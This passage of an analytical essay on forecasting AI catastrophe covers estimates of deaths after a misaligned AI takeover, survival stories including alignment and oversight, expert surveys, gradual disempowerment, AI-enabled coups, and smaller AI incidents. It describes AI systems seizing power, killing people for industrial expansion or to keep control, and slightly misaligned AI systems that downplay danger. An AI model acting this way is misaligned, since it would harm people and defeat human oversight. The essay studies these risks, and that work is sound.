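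Greenblatt gives an 85% chance of at least a slight motive. He then gives a 20% chance that a slight motive doesn't help, because the AI is impatient, because several AI systems are racing each other, or because the AI neglects something so unimportant to it. That leaves 0.85 × 0.8 = 68%, which he rounds to 70%. After allowing for stronger motives, and for AI systems that don't want to expand quickly, he estimates a 15% chance that industrial expansion causes extinction.

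His second reason is the takeover itself. Killing many people might help an AI seize or keep power, and failed takeover attempts could also kill people. He guesses that, if industrial expansion doesn't cause extinction, this cause would kill 25% of people in expectation and have a 5% chance of killing everyone. His third reason is that an AI might actively want people dead, perhaps because training left it with odd preferences about humans. He gives that a 4% chance of causing extinction.

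Together these come to roughly 25% for extinction. In the other 75% of takeovers, he thinks about 35% of people die on average:

0.25 × 100% + 0.75 × 35% ≈ 51%

"Extinction" here means that the takeover causes every human to die within 300 years. Greenblatt imagines most of the deaths happening within a few years, though full extinction could take much longer. He also counts someone as dead if an AI alters their mind without their consent so drastically that they are effectively a different person.

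An expected death toll of half of humanity gives only a minimum for the probability of mass death. On Greenblatt's numbers, at least 46% of takeovers would kill more than a tenth of humanity, and the share could be much higher. These numbers imply that a quarter of takeovers would cause extinction and the rest would kill 35% of people on average. At least 28% of the rest must then kill more than a tenth of humanity. If fewer did, the average would stay below 35% even if those few killed almost everyone and all the others killed exactly a tenth. Adding the extinctions gives 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.28 = 46%.

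Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, wrote in 2026 that he puts the chance of AI takeover in the next ten years at about 35%, and that he mostly agrees with Greenblatt about what would follow. Multiplying the two gives:

- **Extinction:** 0.35 × 0.25 ≈ 9%
- **More than a tenth of humanity dead, including extinction:** at least 0.35 × 0.46 ≈ 16%
- **Expected share of humanity killed:** 0.35 × 0.5 = 17.5%, or about 1.4 billion people

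The 9% is the chance that a takeover happens within ten years and leads to extinction within 300 years of the takeover. In a forecast for the end of 2100, a takeover that had killed most people by then, but not yet everyone, would count as mass death.

People who accept that takeover is possible disagree about how many people would die. One reader of Greenblatt's notes gave at most a 10–15% chance that AI systems would care about humans even slightly, which would make extinction the usual result. Another expects about 89% of people to die given takeover, because the killing is unlikely to stop halfway. This critic argues that people who saw the oceans start to boil would fight, and would either win early or give the AI a reason to exterminate them. The critic compares this to airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody, though about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board. One commenter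 in the forum discussion *But why would the AI kill us?* puts the chance that a takeover involves billions of deaths nearer to 50% than to 99%. Christiano's figures imply a 50% chance that a takeover would kill most people within ten years.

Everyone in this argument is guessing at the motives of AI systems that do not exist yet. These guesses affect the overall chance of extinction less than the chance of takeover does. Replacing Shlegeris's 35% chance of takeover with the 0.5% chance of disempowerment implied by the superforecasters' answers would cut the chance of extinction from 9% to about 0.1%. Greenblatt thinks that even raising the chance of extinction given takeover from 10% to 90% probably shouldn't change what most people do, since a takeover would be terrible either way.

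### Four survival stories

Eli Lifland, a forecaster who reviewed Carlsmith's report, complains in *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* that its framing may push estimates down. It treats catastrophe as something to avoid, when safety may be something that humanity has to work to reach. The philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne make a similar change of framing in *AI Survival Stories*. They look for everything that could save humanity and find four main possibilities:

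- **Technical plateau:** the science is too hard, and AI never becomes powerful enough to destroy humanity.
- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans the research that would make it that powerful.
- **Alignment:** extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals don't lead it to destroy humanity.
- **Oversight:** some powerful AI systems do have such goals, but people reliably detect them and switch them off.

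Humanity is destroyed only if all four stories fail. The probability of this is the chance that the first fails, times the chance that the second fails given that the first has, and so on. If each has a 50% chance of working once the earlier ones have failed, the probability of destruction is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. A pessimist who gives each only a 10% chance gets 66%, and an optimist who gives each 90% gets 0.01%. The paper also includes an example with chances of 10%, 20%, 50% and 40%, in the order above, which gives 21.6%.

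They reject the optimist's numbers because each survival story faces serious difficulties. A technical plateau has to prevent more than superintelligence, because millions of AI systems with roughly human ability could be dangerous if they ran much of the economy and controlled many weapons. A ban has to last even though every country and company could gain by breaking it. Alignment is difficult partly because companies want AI workers that advance their interests against other firms'. Even an AI that ignored humans and left for space would not solve the problem, because developers would try to build another that they could use. Oversight has to work almost perfectly for a very long time while AI systems keep getting more powerful.

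The paper concludes from this that the chance of destruction is significant, "say at least 5%". If the two plateaus together have an 80% chance of saving humanity, there is a 20% chance of extremely powerful AI. To keep the total below 5%, alignment or oversight must then work more than 75% of the time, since a 25% failure rate would give 0.20 × 0.25 = 5%.

People disagree about whether 75% is too high. Good Judgment's superforecasters gave a 95% chance that misaligned AI would not go on to disempower humanity, even if it had already done a trillion dollars of damage. To answer the argument, sceptics have to say which story they are relying on, but if they have already thought about that story, the argument gives them no reason to trust it less.

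The 5% also includes outcomes other than death, since a great fall in population, or people losing the ability to make meaningful choices about their lives, counts as destruction. It covers a few thousand years, a much longer period than most forecasts do. A technical barrier that holds until 2100 might therefore be enough for humanity to survive in the XPT's terms, but not over this longer period.

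### What surveys have found

Surveys show how common these views are. Four results that people often compare came from questions about different outcomes:

| Who answered | Year | Outcome | By when | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 59 AI safety leaders | 2026 | human extinction or permanent disempowerment | 2100 | 25% | 34% |
| 1,321 AI researchers | 2023 | AI causes extinction or similarly permanent, severe disempowerment | no date | 5% | 16.2% |
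| 29 AI experts in the XPT | 2022 | AI kills all but 5,000 people or fewer | 2100 | 3% | – |
| 88 superforecasters in the XPT | 2022 | AI kills all but 5,000 people or fewer | 2100 | 0.38% | – |

The safety leaders attended the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for people who work on threats to humanity's survival. Their estimates, given in February, ranged from 5% to 95%, and half were between 14% and 50%. The question did not mention AI, and one respondent was thinking mostly of nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation. The 25% is a poor guide to how many of them expect people to die, because respondents understood disempowerment differently. One put the probability of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which "may not in itself mean that the future will be bad".

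Critics also objected to the sample. One complained that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared certain views, sent them memos by leading proponents of those views, and then presented the results as the opinion of the field. He guessed that this group represents perhaps 30% of thinking about AI safety. The organisers agreed that a meeting about existential risk attracts worried people, but thought that many participants had answered before reading the memos. Another critic pointed out that someone who thinks AI is fairly safe is unlikely to become an AI safety leader.

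Self-selection can have a large effect on survey estimates. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that people who came to a discussion of AI risk at Harvard gave a mean estimate of 50.5% before it began, on a question adapted from the 2023 survey of AI researchers. The researchers' mean was 16.2%. The wording differed slightly and AI had advanced since the 2023 survey, so not all of the gap comes from who attended.

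The researcher survey has a much broader sample. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports answers from 2,778 people who had published in leading AI journals and conferences. Each respondent got one of three questions at random. The first was the one in the table. The second added "within the next 100 years" and also had a median of 5%. The third asked about the same outcomes, but only if they came from people's inability to control advanced AI, and its median was 10%. Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause these outcomes, so the true probability can't be higher for the third question than for the first. Many people probably choose between round numbers like 5% and 10%, and a small change in wording can move the median from one to the other.

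Respondents disagreed a lot, which these medians don't show. Depending on the question, between 37.8% and 51.4% of them gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction, according to *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025). People also repeat the results as if they were about extinction alone. For example, *The AI Risk Spectrum* gives the mean for the 100-year question, 14.4%, as an estimate of "extinction risk", although the question also included severe disempowerment.

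Only about 15% of the researchers invited took part, so the most frightened may have been more likely to reply. The *FAQ* from AI Impacts, the research group that ran the survey, gives good reasons to doubt this. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and about 95% of those who started the survey finished it. Respondents who had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%. The result therefore probably doesn't come from people who were already very worried, but it does partly reflect the answers of people who had barely considered the question. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* similarly found that many AI experts had little exposure to the basic concepts of AI safety.

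AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, but in October 2025 it still described the results as "coming soon". *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (November 2026) reported putting the first question to 241 language models. Their answers are hard to treat as extra evidence because the models learned from text in which people had already argued about the probability.

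### The case for a low number

The XPT is the main source for the view that AI is unlikely to kill everyone. Its superforecasters gave a 2.13% chance that by 2100 AI will have killed more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, while its AI experts gave 12%. The superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were more likely than AI to kill a tenth of humanity (4%), but less likely to cause extinction (0.074%). Alexander suggests in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* that AI ranked as the most likely cause of extinction because it could deliberately hunt down survivors, while even the worst pandemic might miss some remote islands.

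Hadshar summarises the arguments that the teams gave for low forecasts:

- Killing everyone would be extremely hard to organise. Millions of people live in remote places, and an AI would have little reason to pay the cost of reaching them.
- People would defend themselves, and AI would improve their defences as well as their enemies' weapons.
- AI systems won't have ill intent, and if they want resources they may look for them in space.
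- Governments will regulate AI, and people will see that it is risky to let it control critical systems.
- AI powerful enough to do this may not arrive in time.

Doubts that very capable AI will arrive soon do not fully explain sceptics' low estimates. In the follow-up survey that assumed AGI by 2070, superforecasters still gave only a 1% chance of extinction by 2100. Good Judgment's superforecasters thought APS systems were likely by 2070 but expected people to stay in control of them. Many sceptics accept that very capable AI is coming but doubt that it could defeat everyone who would try to stop it.

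The first argument is only about extinction. An AI could kill billions of people and leave a few million alive in the Amazon and the Arctic, or it could control the future without killing anyone. The argument also assumes that an AI would have to find and kill people one place at a time. If Greenblatt is right about industrial expansion, an AI could make the whole planet uninhabitable without having to find anyone.

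There is only thin evidence that the lower forecasts come from better forecasters. XPT participants who were best at predicting other people's answers gave lower estimates of extinction by 2100, with a median of 0.088% among the top fifth of superforecasters (16 people) and 0.24% among the top fifth of experts (5 people). The superforecasters scored better than the experts at this mainly because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, whom they may have known well. Their record of accuracy comes mostly from short-term questions about politics and economics. One participant disputes that most superforecasters engaged deeply with the arguments, and says his group hardly argued at all. The tournament ended a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

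A low probability of extinction can still be a serious risk. A 0.38% chance of killing eight billion people has an expected death toll of about 30 million. When the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the threats to humanity, the superforecasters gave AI the largest share.

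## How could people survive and still be permanently worse off?

A forecast that counts only deaths leaves out futures in which billions of people survive but permanently lose control of their societies. This could happen if misaligned AI systems took over but spared most people, if people gradually gave up control through many ordinary decisions to rely on AI, or if a small group used AI to take power and keep it.

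### Gradual disempowerment

In 2025 Kulveit and colleagues gave the slow version its usual name, "gradual disempowerment". Their argument starts with why societies serve people's interests. One reason is that people vote and choose what to buy. Another is that governments, companies and armies need human work, so they have to keep enough people alive, trained and willing to cooperate. This second source of influence is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it.

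AI could remove it in four steps:

1. AI systems become better and cheaper than people at most work, including management and other work that needs judgement, and employers replace people with them.
2. Companies and governments come to depend less on human workers, soldiers and taxpayers.
3. Strikes, resignations and tax revolts lose their force, so institutions have less reason to serve people.
4. People also find it harder to use their votes and their money, because they earn less and understand less about how decisions are made.

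This can happen without any AI system seeking power. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) summarises how the process would look in three areas. In the economy, people would lose their jobs and their part in economic decisions. In culture, AI would produce much of what people read and watch, and might exploit their psychological weaknesses. In politics, AI would run an effective bureaucracy in which citizens have little say.

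Losses in one area make losses in others harder to reverse. People without wages have less to spend on political campaigns, and a government that doesn't need their taxes has less reason to protect their incomes. Media made by AI could persuade them that handing over more decisions is sensible. Culture also loses a safeguard against harmful beliefs. In the past, a group whose beliefs made its members unable to work or stay alive would shrink and lose out to others. If AI does the work, a group can prosper while holding beliefs that are very bad for people.

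### Two related mechanisms

Christiano's whimper has a similar outcome, but it starts with a technical problem. Trial and error works well for goals that people can measure quickly. *What failure looks like* gives the example of an AI that learns to persuade Bob to vote for Alice by trying many messages and keeping the ones that work. Trial and error could not teach it to help Bob work out whether Alice would create the kind of society he wants, because nobody can measure whether it succeeded. People therefore give AI systems measurable substitutes for what they care about, and over time, pursuing the substitutes stops producing what people want. For example, a police force that aims to reduce complaints might suppress them instead. Investors might own increasingly valuable shares while their advisers manipulate them into believing that their money is changing the world.

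At first people notice such failures and choose better measures. Eventually the system becomes too complicated for people to repair without more AI, which also pursues something measurable.

In Christiano's "whimper" scenario, the AI systems pursue the wrong goals. Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose control even if each AI did roughly what its developer wanted, because companies and states would use AI to serve their own interests. Someone who expects researchers to solve alignment can therefore dismiss Christiano's scenario but still has to consider gradual disempowerment.

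Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) sets out an "accumulative" hypothesis, in which many smaller harms from AI, such as manipulation, mass surveillance, cyberattacks and lost jobs, gradually weaken democratic institutions, markets and trust between people. These systems depend on one another, so once they are weakened, a modest shock can set off failures that spread between them until civilisation collapses for good. Because it ends in a sudden collapse, this scenario doesn't count as a whimper here. It is closer to Christiano's bang, but doesn't require AI systems that seek influence. Under the first-match rule, a collapse that killed more than a tenth of humanity within five years would count as mass death, and a less deadly but permanent one would count as lasting loss.

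Kasirzadeh also shows why some estimates of existential risk may leave out gradual decline. She quotes Ord as using "catastrophe" to mean "a single decisive event", rather than a combination of events whose combined effect is bad. A forecaster who uses the word this way could think gradual decline very likely and still report a low probability of existential catastrophe.

### Would people notice and correct it?

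The main objection to gradual disempowerment is that people with trustworthy AI would see what was happening and stop it. Davidson (2025) makes this case for each of the three areas in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*.

In the economy, people would lose their wages but still own the companies, land and computers, and would receive the income from them. Aligned AI could invest that income for them. Even if AI systems earned wages, people could quickly make more copies of them, which might push those wages down to the cost of running the AI, and governments could tax anything above that. In culture, people with money would still decide what to pay for. People harmed by AI-made content would visibly do badly, and others would copy those who were flourishing. In politics, a few dozen people control the leading states and AI companies. If alignment were solved, truthful AI systems could warn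 them that they were about to lose power, and they would have strong reason to listen.

Davidson accepts that this could leave most people with very little power, because a small fraction of humanity owns most of the capital, but he doubts that everyone would lose power. He thinks the most convincing versions of this scenario either require misaligned AI or end with a few people in charge. He guesses that a future in which researchers solve alignment but all humans still lose power is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

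He also expects the slow pace to help. A takeover or a coup might leave no time to respond, but people could study a gradual loss as it happened and use AI to help reverse it. Meanwhile, millions of AI systems might work on alignment for years, thinking more than a hundred times faster than people. So moderately misaligned AI might not last long enough to cause a slow decline.

The usual reply is that people could see the problem and still be unable to make the sacrifices needed to solve it. In the discussion of *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI*, one of Kulveit's co-authors writes that even fully aligned personal AI representatives would not necessarily solve important collective action problems, in which everyone would gain from restraint but each has a reason to cheat.

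Suppose two rival companies each decide whether to keep people in charge of important decisions. If both do, each earns 10 a year. If both hand the decisions to AI, each earns 7, because customers and workers become poorer. If only one hands them over, it moves faster and earns 12, while its rival earns 4. Each company earns more by handing over decisions, whatever the other does (12 instead of 10, or 7 instead of 4), so both end up with 7. An honest AI adviser could explain this to both companies, but handing over decisions would still earn each of them more.

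Davidson answers that the same few companies and states would face this choice again and again, which makes cooperation possible. In the example, suppose each company keeps people in charge until its rival stops doing so, and then hands over decisions for good. Let δ be the value of next year's earnings compared with this year's. Cheating gains 2 now and loses 3 in every later year, so restraint pays if

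3δ / (1 − δ) ≥ 2, which means δ ≥ 0.4

Most companies value next year's earnings at far more than 40% of this year's, so cooperation should be easy if each company can see what the other is doing and cheating brings no permanent lead. If one year's advantage were enough to drive a rival out of business or win a war, the rival couldn't punish the cheating later. Christiano expects something like this between countries. He thinks some may "really put on the brakes" but will rapidly fall behind economically and militarily.

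People might also not want to hear the warnings. To make the argument as strong as he can, Davidson imagines about 20 leading AI companies, several rival geopolitical blocs, and hundreds of smaller firms selling AI products. In this scenario, using slightly misaligned AI brings an advantage, and people adopt beliefs that justify using it. They stop caring about what happens in 20 years, choose AI systems that play down the danger, and decide that an AI may as well spend resources on its own projects. People who object use AI less and start fewer companies, so their share of the economy shrinks. Davidson found this version more convincing than he had expected.

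Defenders of Kulveit's argument also doubt that formal ownership would protect people, because property rights depend on a state that enforces them. Someone who loses their savings today can go back to work, but someone living on investments in a world without jobs could not. They also point out that British officials still collect taxes in the king's name, although he has almost no say over them. Critics reply that English kings knew they were losing power, and that the history of the monarchy looks more like a violent takeover than a slow drift. Parliament fought a civil war against Charles I and had him beheaded, and later kings gave way partly because they knew what could happen if they refused.

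Jedlička objects more generally that Kulveit and Kasirzadeh include only feedback that makes matters worse. In their scenarios, societies slide towards disaster without serious opposition, but historically people have organised against changes that threatened them, often before the threat arrived. People act on what they expect. For example, customers who expect a bank to fail withdraw their money and cause it to fail. Fear of AI could therefore set off mass movements or conflict long before AI replaces most workers. This makes a smooth decline less likely, though the conflict itself could do great harm.

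Barak also expects resistance to work, as long as democracy survives. In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, he argues that if AI hurts most voters economically, the government will have to address it. So the disagreement is mostly about whether a country that protects its people can keep up with countries that don't.

### Power seizure

People could also lose their influence because someone sets out to take it. A would-be dictator has always needed soldiers to follow orders, police to arrest opponents, and officials to keep the tax system and electricity supply running. If enough of them refuse, the attempt fails. Davidson and co-authors argued in 2025 that AI could remove the need for their cooperation, because a small group that controlled capable enough AI could use it for work that now takes thousands of willing people. Barak gives the example of a government that sends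 AI tax inspectors after its political opponents. Human inspectors might object, but the AI ones "would not leak, whistleblow, or resign".

Barak sees several other weaknesses in democratic countries' defences. The laws that limit government power were written without AI in mind, so they may not prevent mass surveillance or the automated identification of anonymous critics. Courts and legislatures have been slower to adapt to AI than the executive branch they are supposed to check. The best models may be available to only a few people.

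AI developers could train their systems to refuse to help with a coup, but Barak thinks that relying on this is "doomed to fail". An AI working inside a classified military system knows little about the outside world and may be unable to tell an illegal order from a legitimate one. Armed forces will also want systems that follow predictable rules and seldom refuse. He would prefer to give courts, legislators, journalists and citizens powerful AI of their own to watch the government. An AI monitor can read far more documents than a human inspector, and its operators can let it see more secrets because they can erase its memory afterwards.

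Alexander, however, argues in *My AI Opinions* that a plot of this kind would be hard to carry out. He says he cannot make the corporate version "hang together", because the chief executive would need help from members of the team that trains the AI's values and from security staff, who ought to notice unauthorised changes. He compares this to a hospital chief executive getting doctors to kill political enemies through deliberate medical errors, and calls such conspiracies "rare and difficult". He finds the government version scarier, but expects the American public to have many chances to discover and prevent it.

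The strength of this protection depends on how many people have to know about the plot. If each of them has an independent 10% chance of exposing it, the chance that it stays secret is about 12% with 20 people (0.9²⁰) and about 73% with three (0.9³). Alexander describes a company in which people still do the training and security work. If AI took over most of those jobs, the plot could need fewer accomplices, and his argument would weaken as AI became more useful to a dictator. A government with legal control of the AI might not need secrecy at all.

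A coup also has to last to count as a power seizure. Past dictatorships have often ended when the army changed sides or when the ruler died without a strong successor. Loyal AI security forces would make a military defection less likely, but they would not settle who inherits control.

Power can also become concentrated without anyone plotting to seize it. Davidson describes a future in which the owners of capital, company executives and government officials let competition run its course, and everyone else loses influence. A small group would end up in control, as after a coup, but a forecast of coups would not include this future.

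### The available numbers

The largest survey result on this subject is about authoritarian government. In the ninth round of LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how many of the world's ten largest economies the Economist Intelligence Unit's Democracy Index would class as authoritarian in 2040. The index currently classes two of them that way, China and Russia. If AI progress by 2030 is rapid, the median expert gives a roughly 25% chance of four or more and a 5% chance of five or more. Four would mean that two of today's eight democracies in the group (the United States, Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom, India, France, Italy and Canada) had become authoritarian.

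Without any assumption about AI progress, the median forecast is that the number will stay at about two. A forecaster whose middle estimate is two could still give four or more a 15% chance, so rapid progress might raise that chance by only 10 percentage points, to 25%. The experts who gave higher numbers argued that rapid progress would strengthen the tools of surveillance, censorship and repression.

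The 25% is only a proxy for lasting loss, and it could be too high or too low. Democracies that fail by 2040 may recover by 2060, as many have in the past. They may also fail for reasons unrelated to AI, since the estimate assumes rapid AI progress but covers failures from any cause. And if two of the eight democracies became authoritarian, the other six would still be democracies, which is far from a small group controlling the world.

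On the other hand, the index could miss a whimper entirely. A country could still score well if it kept free elections, a free press and independent courts while AI systems made nearly all the important decisions. The index also has a "hybrid regime" category between democracy and authoritarian rule, so a country could lose much of its democracy without adding to the count.

Three people's estimates of lasting loss range from 15% to around 40%, but each covers several outcomes. One commenter in the online debate about Kulveit's paper gives around 40% to "something in the ballpark of" gradual disempowerment, extreme concentration of power and loss of democracy. The same commenter gives about 10% to a direct takeover by scheming AI after developers have taken precautions. Alexander's 24% for permanently curtailed potential includes the risk of nuclear war. Christiano's 15% for irreversible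 damage without a takeover or mass death covers only the ten years after powerful AI arrives, so it would exclude a decline that took 40 years.

Davidson gives a ratio instead of a probability. He considers it ten times less likely that all humans are disempowered with alignment solved than that there is extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. If someone put 20% on the latter, his ratio would imply about 2% for the former. The commenter's 40% doesn't contradict this, because concentration of power could account for most of it.

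### Why gradual decline is hard to forecast

A whimper is hard to date. Christiano writes that people may never agree that things have gone wrong, partly because many really will be getting richer for a while. Two forecasters looking at the same country in 2045 could disagree about whether a whimper had already happened. Kasirzadeh does not specify the critical thresholds for the accumulating harms she describes, and suggests that experts should update them as society and technology change. Updating them may be sensible for regulators, but a forecaster needs a threshold that stays fixed until the deadline.

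People also disagree about the baseline, which is how much influence humans have today. One voter among 100 million already has very little influence over national policy, and even prime ministers and chief executives are often constrained by the institutions they lead. Someone who thinks ordinary people have almost no power today will see less to lose than someone who thinks democracy works well.

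Whether it would be bad for people to lose control to AI but live comfortably depends partly on values. Davidson argues that handing decisions to aligned AI could be very good, because people are selfish, closed-minded and often incompetent. He compares keeping humans in charge to letting a ten-year-old make big decisions, and thinks not handing over control could be "a grave mistake". Barak objects to rule by AI for the same reason he objects to rule by a small group, even if people are well off. If both gave a 60% chance that AI will make almost all important decisions by 2100 and that people will live well, Barak would count the whole 60% as a bad outcome, while Davidson might count most of it as success.

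The process could also distort the evidence of what people have lost. If AI systems learn to raise reported satisfaction and reduce complaints, surveys will show people becoming happier and more secure even as they lose control. Any indicator that companies or governments try to improve could stop measuring that loss accurately.

### What a question that can be settled would need

A forecasting question about gradual decline has to replace words such as "influence" and "permanent" with things that people can check. It could be built from parts like these, though other thresholds would be just as defensible:

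| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Place | At least five of the ten countries that had the largest economies in 2025 |
| Deadline | The end of 2060 |
| Baseline | Each country's own average for 2015–2025 |
| Economic influence | The poorer 90% of people receive less than half their baseline share of national income, counting wages, investments and benefits |
| Political influence | When at least two-thirds of adults want a change in policy, the government makes it less than half as often as in the baseline period |
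| Power to reverse | Courts or elected officials have ordered a major AI-run public service to change or shut down, and have failed to make this happen within a year |
| Duration | All three conditions hold for ten years in a row |
| Judges | A panel chosen in advance, which collects its own data and does not rely on the AI systems it is judging |

The economic condition includes investments and benefits because wages could disappear while most people live well on other income, which Davidson thinks may be possible. This condition alone is not enough, because people who depend on benefits could have a large income but no way to stop a government from cutting it. Forecasters compare each country with its own past, so they don't have to agree on how much power people have today.

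The political condition has a weakness. If AI-made media persuaded people to want whatever the government was already doing, the government would appear very responsive. The judges could reduce this problem, but not rule it out, by asking about a fixed list of issues and comparing people who see a lot of AI-made content with people who see little.

The table doesn't cover whether people are worse off, so Davidson and Barak could agree on the probability and still disagree about whether the result would be a catastrophe. To distinguish a power seizure from a gradual handover to AI, the judges would also have to record who makes the important decisions at the deadline.

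Nobody can observe permanence by 2060, so a forecaster has to add a judgement about what happens afterwards. Let Y mean that the panel answers yes, and L that people have lost their influence for good:

P(L) = P(L|Y) P(Y) + P(L|not Y) P(not Y)

Suppose a forecaster gives a 15% chance of a yes, a 40% chance of a permanent loss if the answer is yes, and a 2% chance of one if the answer is no. The total chance of a permanent loss is 0.40 × 0.15 + 0.02 × 0.85 = 7.7%. By 2060 the panel could settle only whether the answer was yes. But the income and policy measures would be available every year, so forecasters could also predict their values for 2030 and 2035 and see much sooner whose predictions were closer.

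## How likely is grave harm limited to one place, group or period?

A failed power grid, a cyberattack on hospitals, a military accident and a terrorist attack would usually count as concentrated harm, the fourth class in the first-match rule. It includes disasters that kill anywhere from a few dozen people to hundreds of millions.

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical attack of this kind in detail. A terrorist uses AI to design a nerve agent, makes it in a laboratory and leaves traces of it in twenty New York subway cars. About 5,000 people ride in those cars before the system shuts down. This could be one of the deadliest terrorist attacks in history, but the city and the country would recover.

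Accidents can be just as serious. Vedomosti's *Нейросеть чуть не спровоцировала войну Китая и США* (2026) relays a CNN report that, during the war between the United States and Iran in the spring of 2026, an American analyst used AI to process data and it wrongly identified a Chinese ship as carrying parts for a nuclear programme. An intelligence report, also prepared with AI, then raised the alarm. Aircraft were already carrying special forces to seize the ship when a manual check found the mistake. CNN's sources thought the operation could have started an armed conflict between the United States and China. Slashdot's *Error-Prone AI Nearly Sparked World War Three Last Month* (2026) says that what appears to be the same story has not yet been independently verified.

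### The LEAP forecast

In the ninth round of LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely an AI-driven event is to kill at least 50 people or do at least $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. The median expert gave 62%, the median superforecaster 70% and the public 35%. Forecasters most often expected the cause to be a cyberattack or an error that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. Military systems came next, followed by transport accidents and people deliberately using AI as a weapon.

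Both experts and superforecasters thought that, if such an event happens at all, there is a one-in-four chance that it comes by 2031 and an even chance that it comes by 2035. For the experts, that works out at about 16% by 2031 and 31% by 2035. (Multiplying medians like this is only approximate.)

These numbers almost exactly match a constant risk of 4% a year, which, starting in mid-2026, would give 17% by the start of 2031, 29% by the start of 2035 and 63% by the end of 2050. A constant risk is odd, because AI will probably be much more capable in 2045 than in 2027, and many more systems will depend on it. Perhaps forecasters expect safeguards to improve at about the same pace as the dangers grow. Uncertainty could also hide a rising risk, because each year without a disaster would be evidence that AI is safer than people feared, which lowers the forecast for later years.

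The death threshold is far lower than the financial one. US agencies value preventing a death at roughly $10 million, so 50 deaths are equivalent to about $500 million, a two-hundredth of the $100 billion financial threshold. A cyberattack that did $60 billion of damage and killed nobody would meet neither threshold. It would count under the definition in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), which sets the threshold for an AI catastrophe at dozens of casualties or billions of dollars in damage, in line with a California law and China's most severe tier of disaster.

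Some forecasters think large disasters are much more likely than the LEAP panel does. In October 2025, users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave a 40% chance that an AI malfunction would cause at least 1,000 deaths or $200 billion of damage before 2032. Any such event should also meet LEAP's lower threshold, but a constant 4% a year gives only about a 20% chance of meeting that threshold by then. The two groups' forecasts therefore differ by at least a factor of two.

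### Has an event already met the threshold?

The answer depends mostly on what counts as "AI-driven". In Reason's *AI is already killing people—and governments are to blame* (2026), Matthew Petti points to militaries that rely on AI software for surveillance and targeting. Suppose such software recommends a building as a target, an officer approves the strike, and 60 people die. If AI only needs to have contributed to the deaths, this event meets the threshold. If AI must have been necessary for them, someone has to show that the officer would have chosen differently without the software, which is very hard to do from outside an army.

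Counting reported incidents would not establish how likely such harm is either. The AI Incident Database records publicly documented allegations of harm or near harm, and its editors do not judge whether every claim is true (Atherton and McGregor, 2026, *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*).

Victims of cyber-enabled crime reported nearly $21 billion in losses to the FBI in 2025, more than double the 2022 figure. Many of these crimes don't involve AI. At that rate, cumulative losses could pass $100 billion within a few years, but a forecast about single events would miss them because they come from a huge number of separate crimes.

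### The MIT Delphi study

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), which found more than a 10% chance of catastrophe for 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk, used a different method. Its 272 experts took part in a Delphi study, in which they answered anonymously, read one another's reasons and then revised their answers. The study had three rounds between September and November 2025, and its forecasts cover the five years to late 2030.

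For each risk in their own field, experts divided 100 points among five levels of severity. They did this once for "business as usual", with no new measures against AI risks, and once for "pragmatic mitigations", in which companies and governments make cost-effective efforts. MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the study, defined the levels for ten kinds of harm, including these two:

| Level | Deaths | Financial loss |
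|---|---|---|
| Negligible | none, at most minor injuries | under $10,000 |
| Minor | none, but moderate to severe injuries | $10,000 to $1 million |
| Substantial | 1 to 99 | $1 million to $100 million |
| Severe | up to 1 million | $100 million to $10 billion |
| Catastrophic | more than 1 million | $100 billion or more |

A loss of $50 billion does not fit any of the levels. The researchers had planned to start the top level at $10 billion, but raised the threshold after testing because some AI-related risks already cause more damage than that every year.

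One expert on discrimination by AI put 70 points on "substantial" and 30 on "severe" under business as usual, leaving none for "catastrophic". The average expert was more pessimistic about most other risks. These are the average points for "catastrophic" on four of the five risks with the highest average severity, with 95% intervals in brackets:

| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
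|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Centralisation of power | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |

False information, the fifth risk, had an estimated probability of 12.8% under business as usual. With mitigations, environmental harm (12%) and inequality and unemployment (11%) also stayed above 10%, and no risk fell below 5%.

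The average severity rating also implies a minimum probability of "severe" harm. On a scale from 1 to 5, experts gave dangerous capabilities an average severity of 3.49, with a 21.5% chance of level 5 ("catastrophic"). An average that high requires at least a 6% chance of level 4 ("severe"), even if all the remaining probability is on level 3. The experts therefore gave at least a 27% chance of severe or catastrophic harm from dangerous capabilities by late 2030. If they also put 10% on level 2, level 4 would need 16%, and the total would be about 37%.

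These estimates are hard to reconcile with LEAP's. The LEAP experts gave about a 16% chance by 2031 to an event that kills 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, while the Delphi experts gave 21.5% to catastrophic harm from just one of 24 risks over nearly the same period. Much of the difference probably comes from the definition. MIT FutureTech told experts to use the highest level that any kind of harm reached, and "catastrophic" includes a total surveillance state and a global breakdown of truth and trust, so the 21.5% is not the probability of a million deaths. Harm could also build up over the five years instead of coming from one event.

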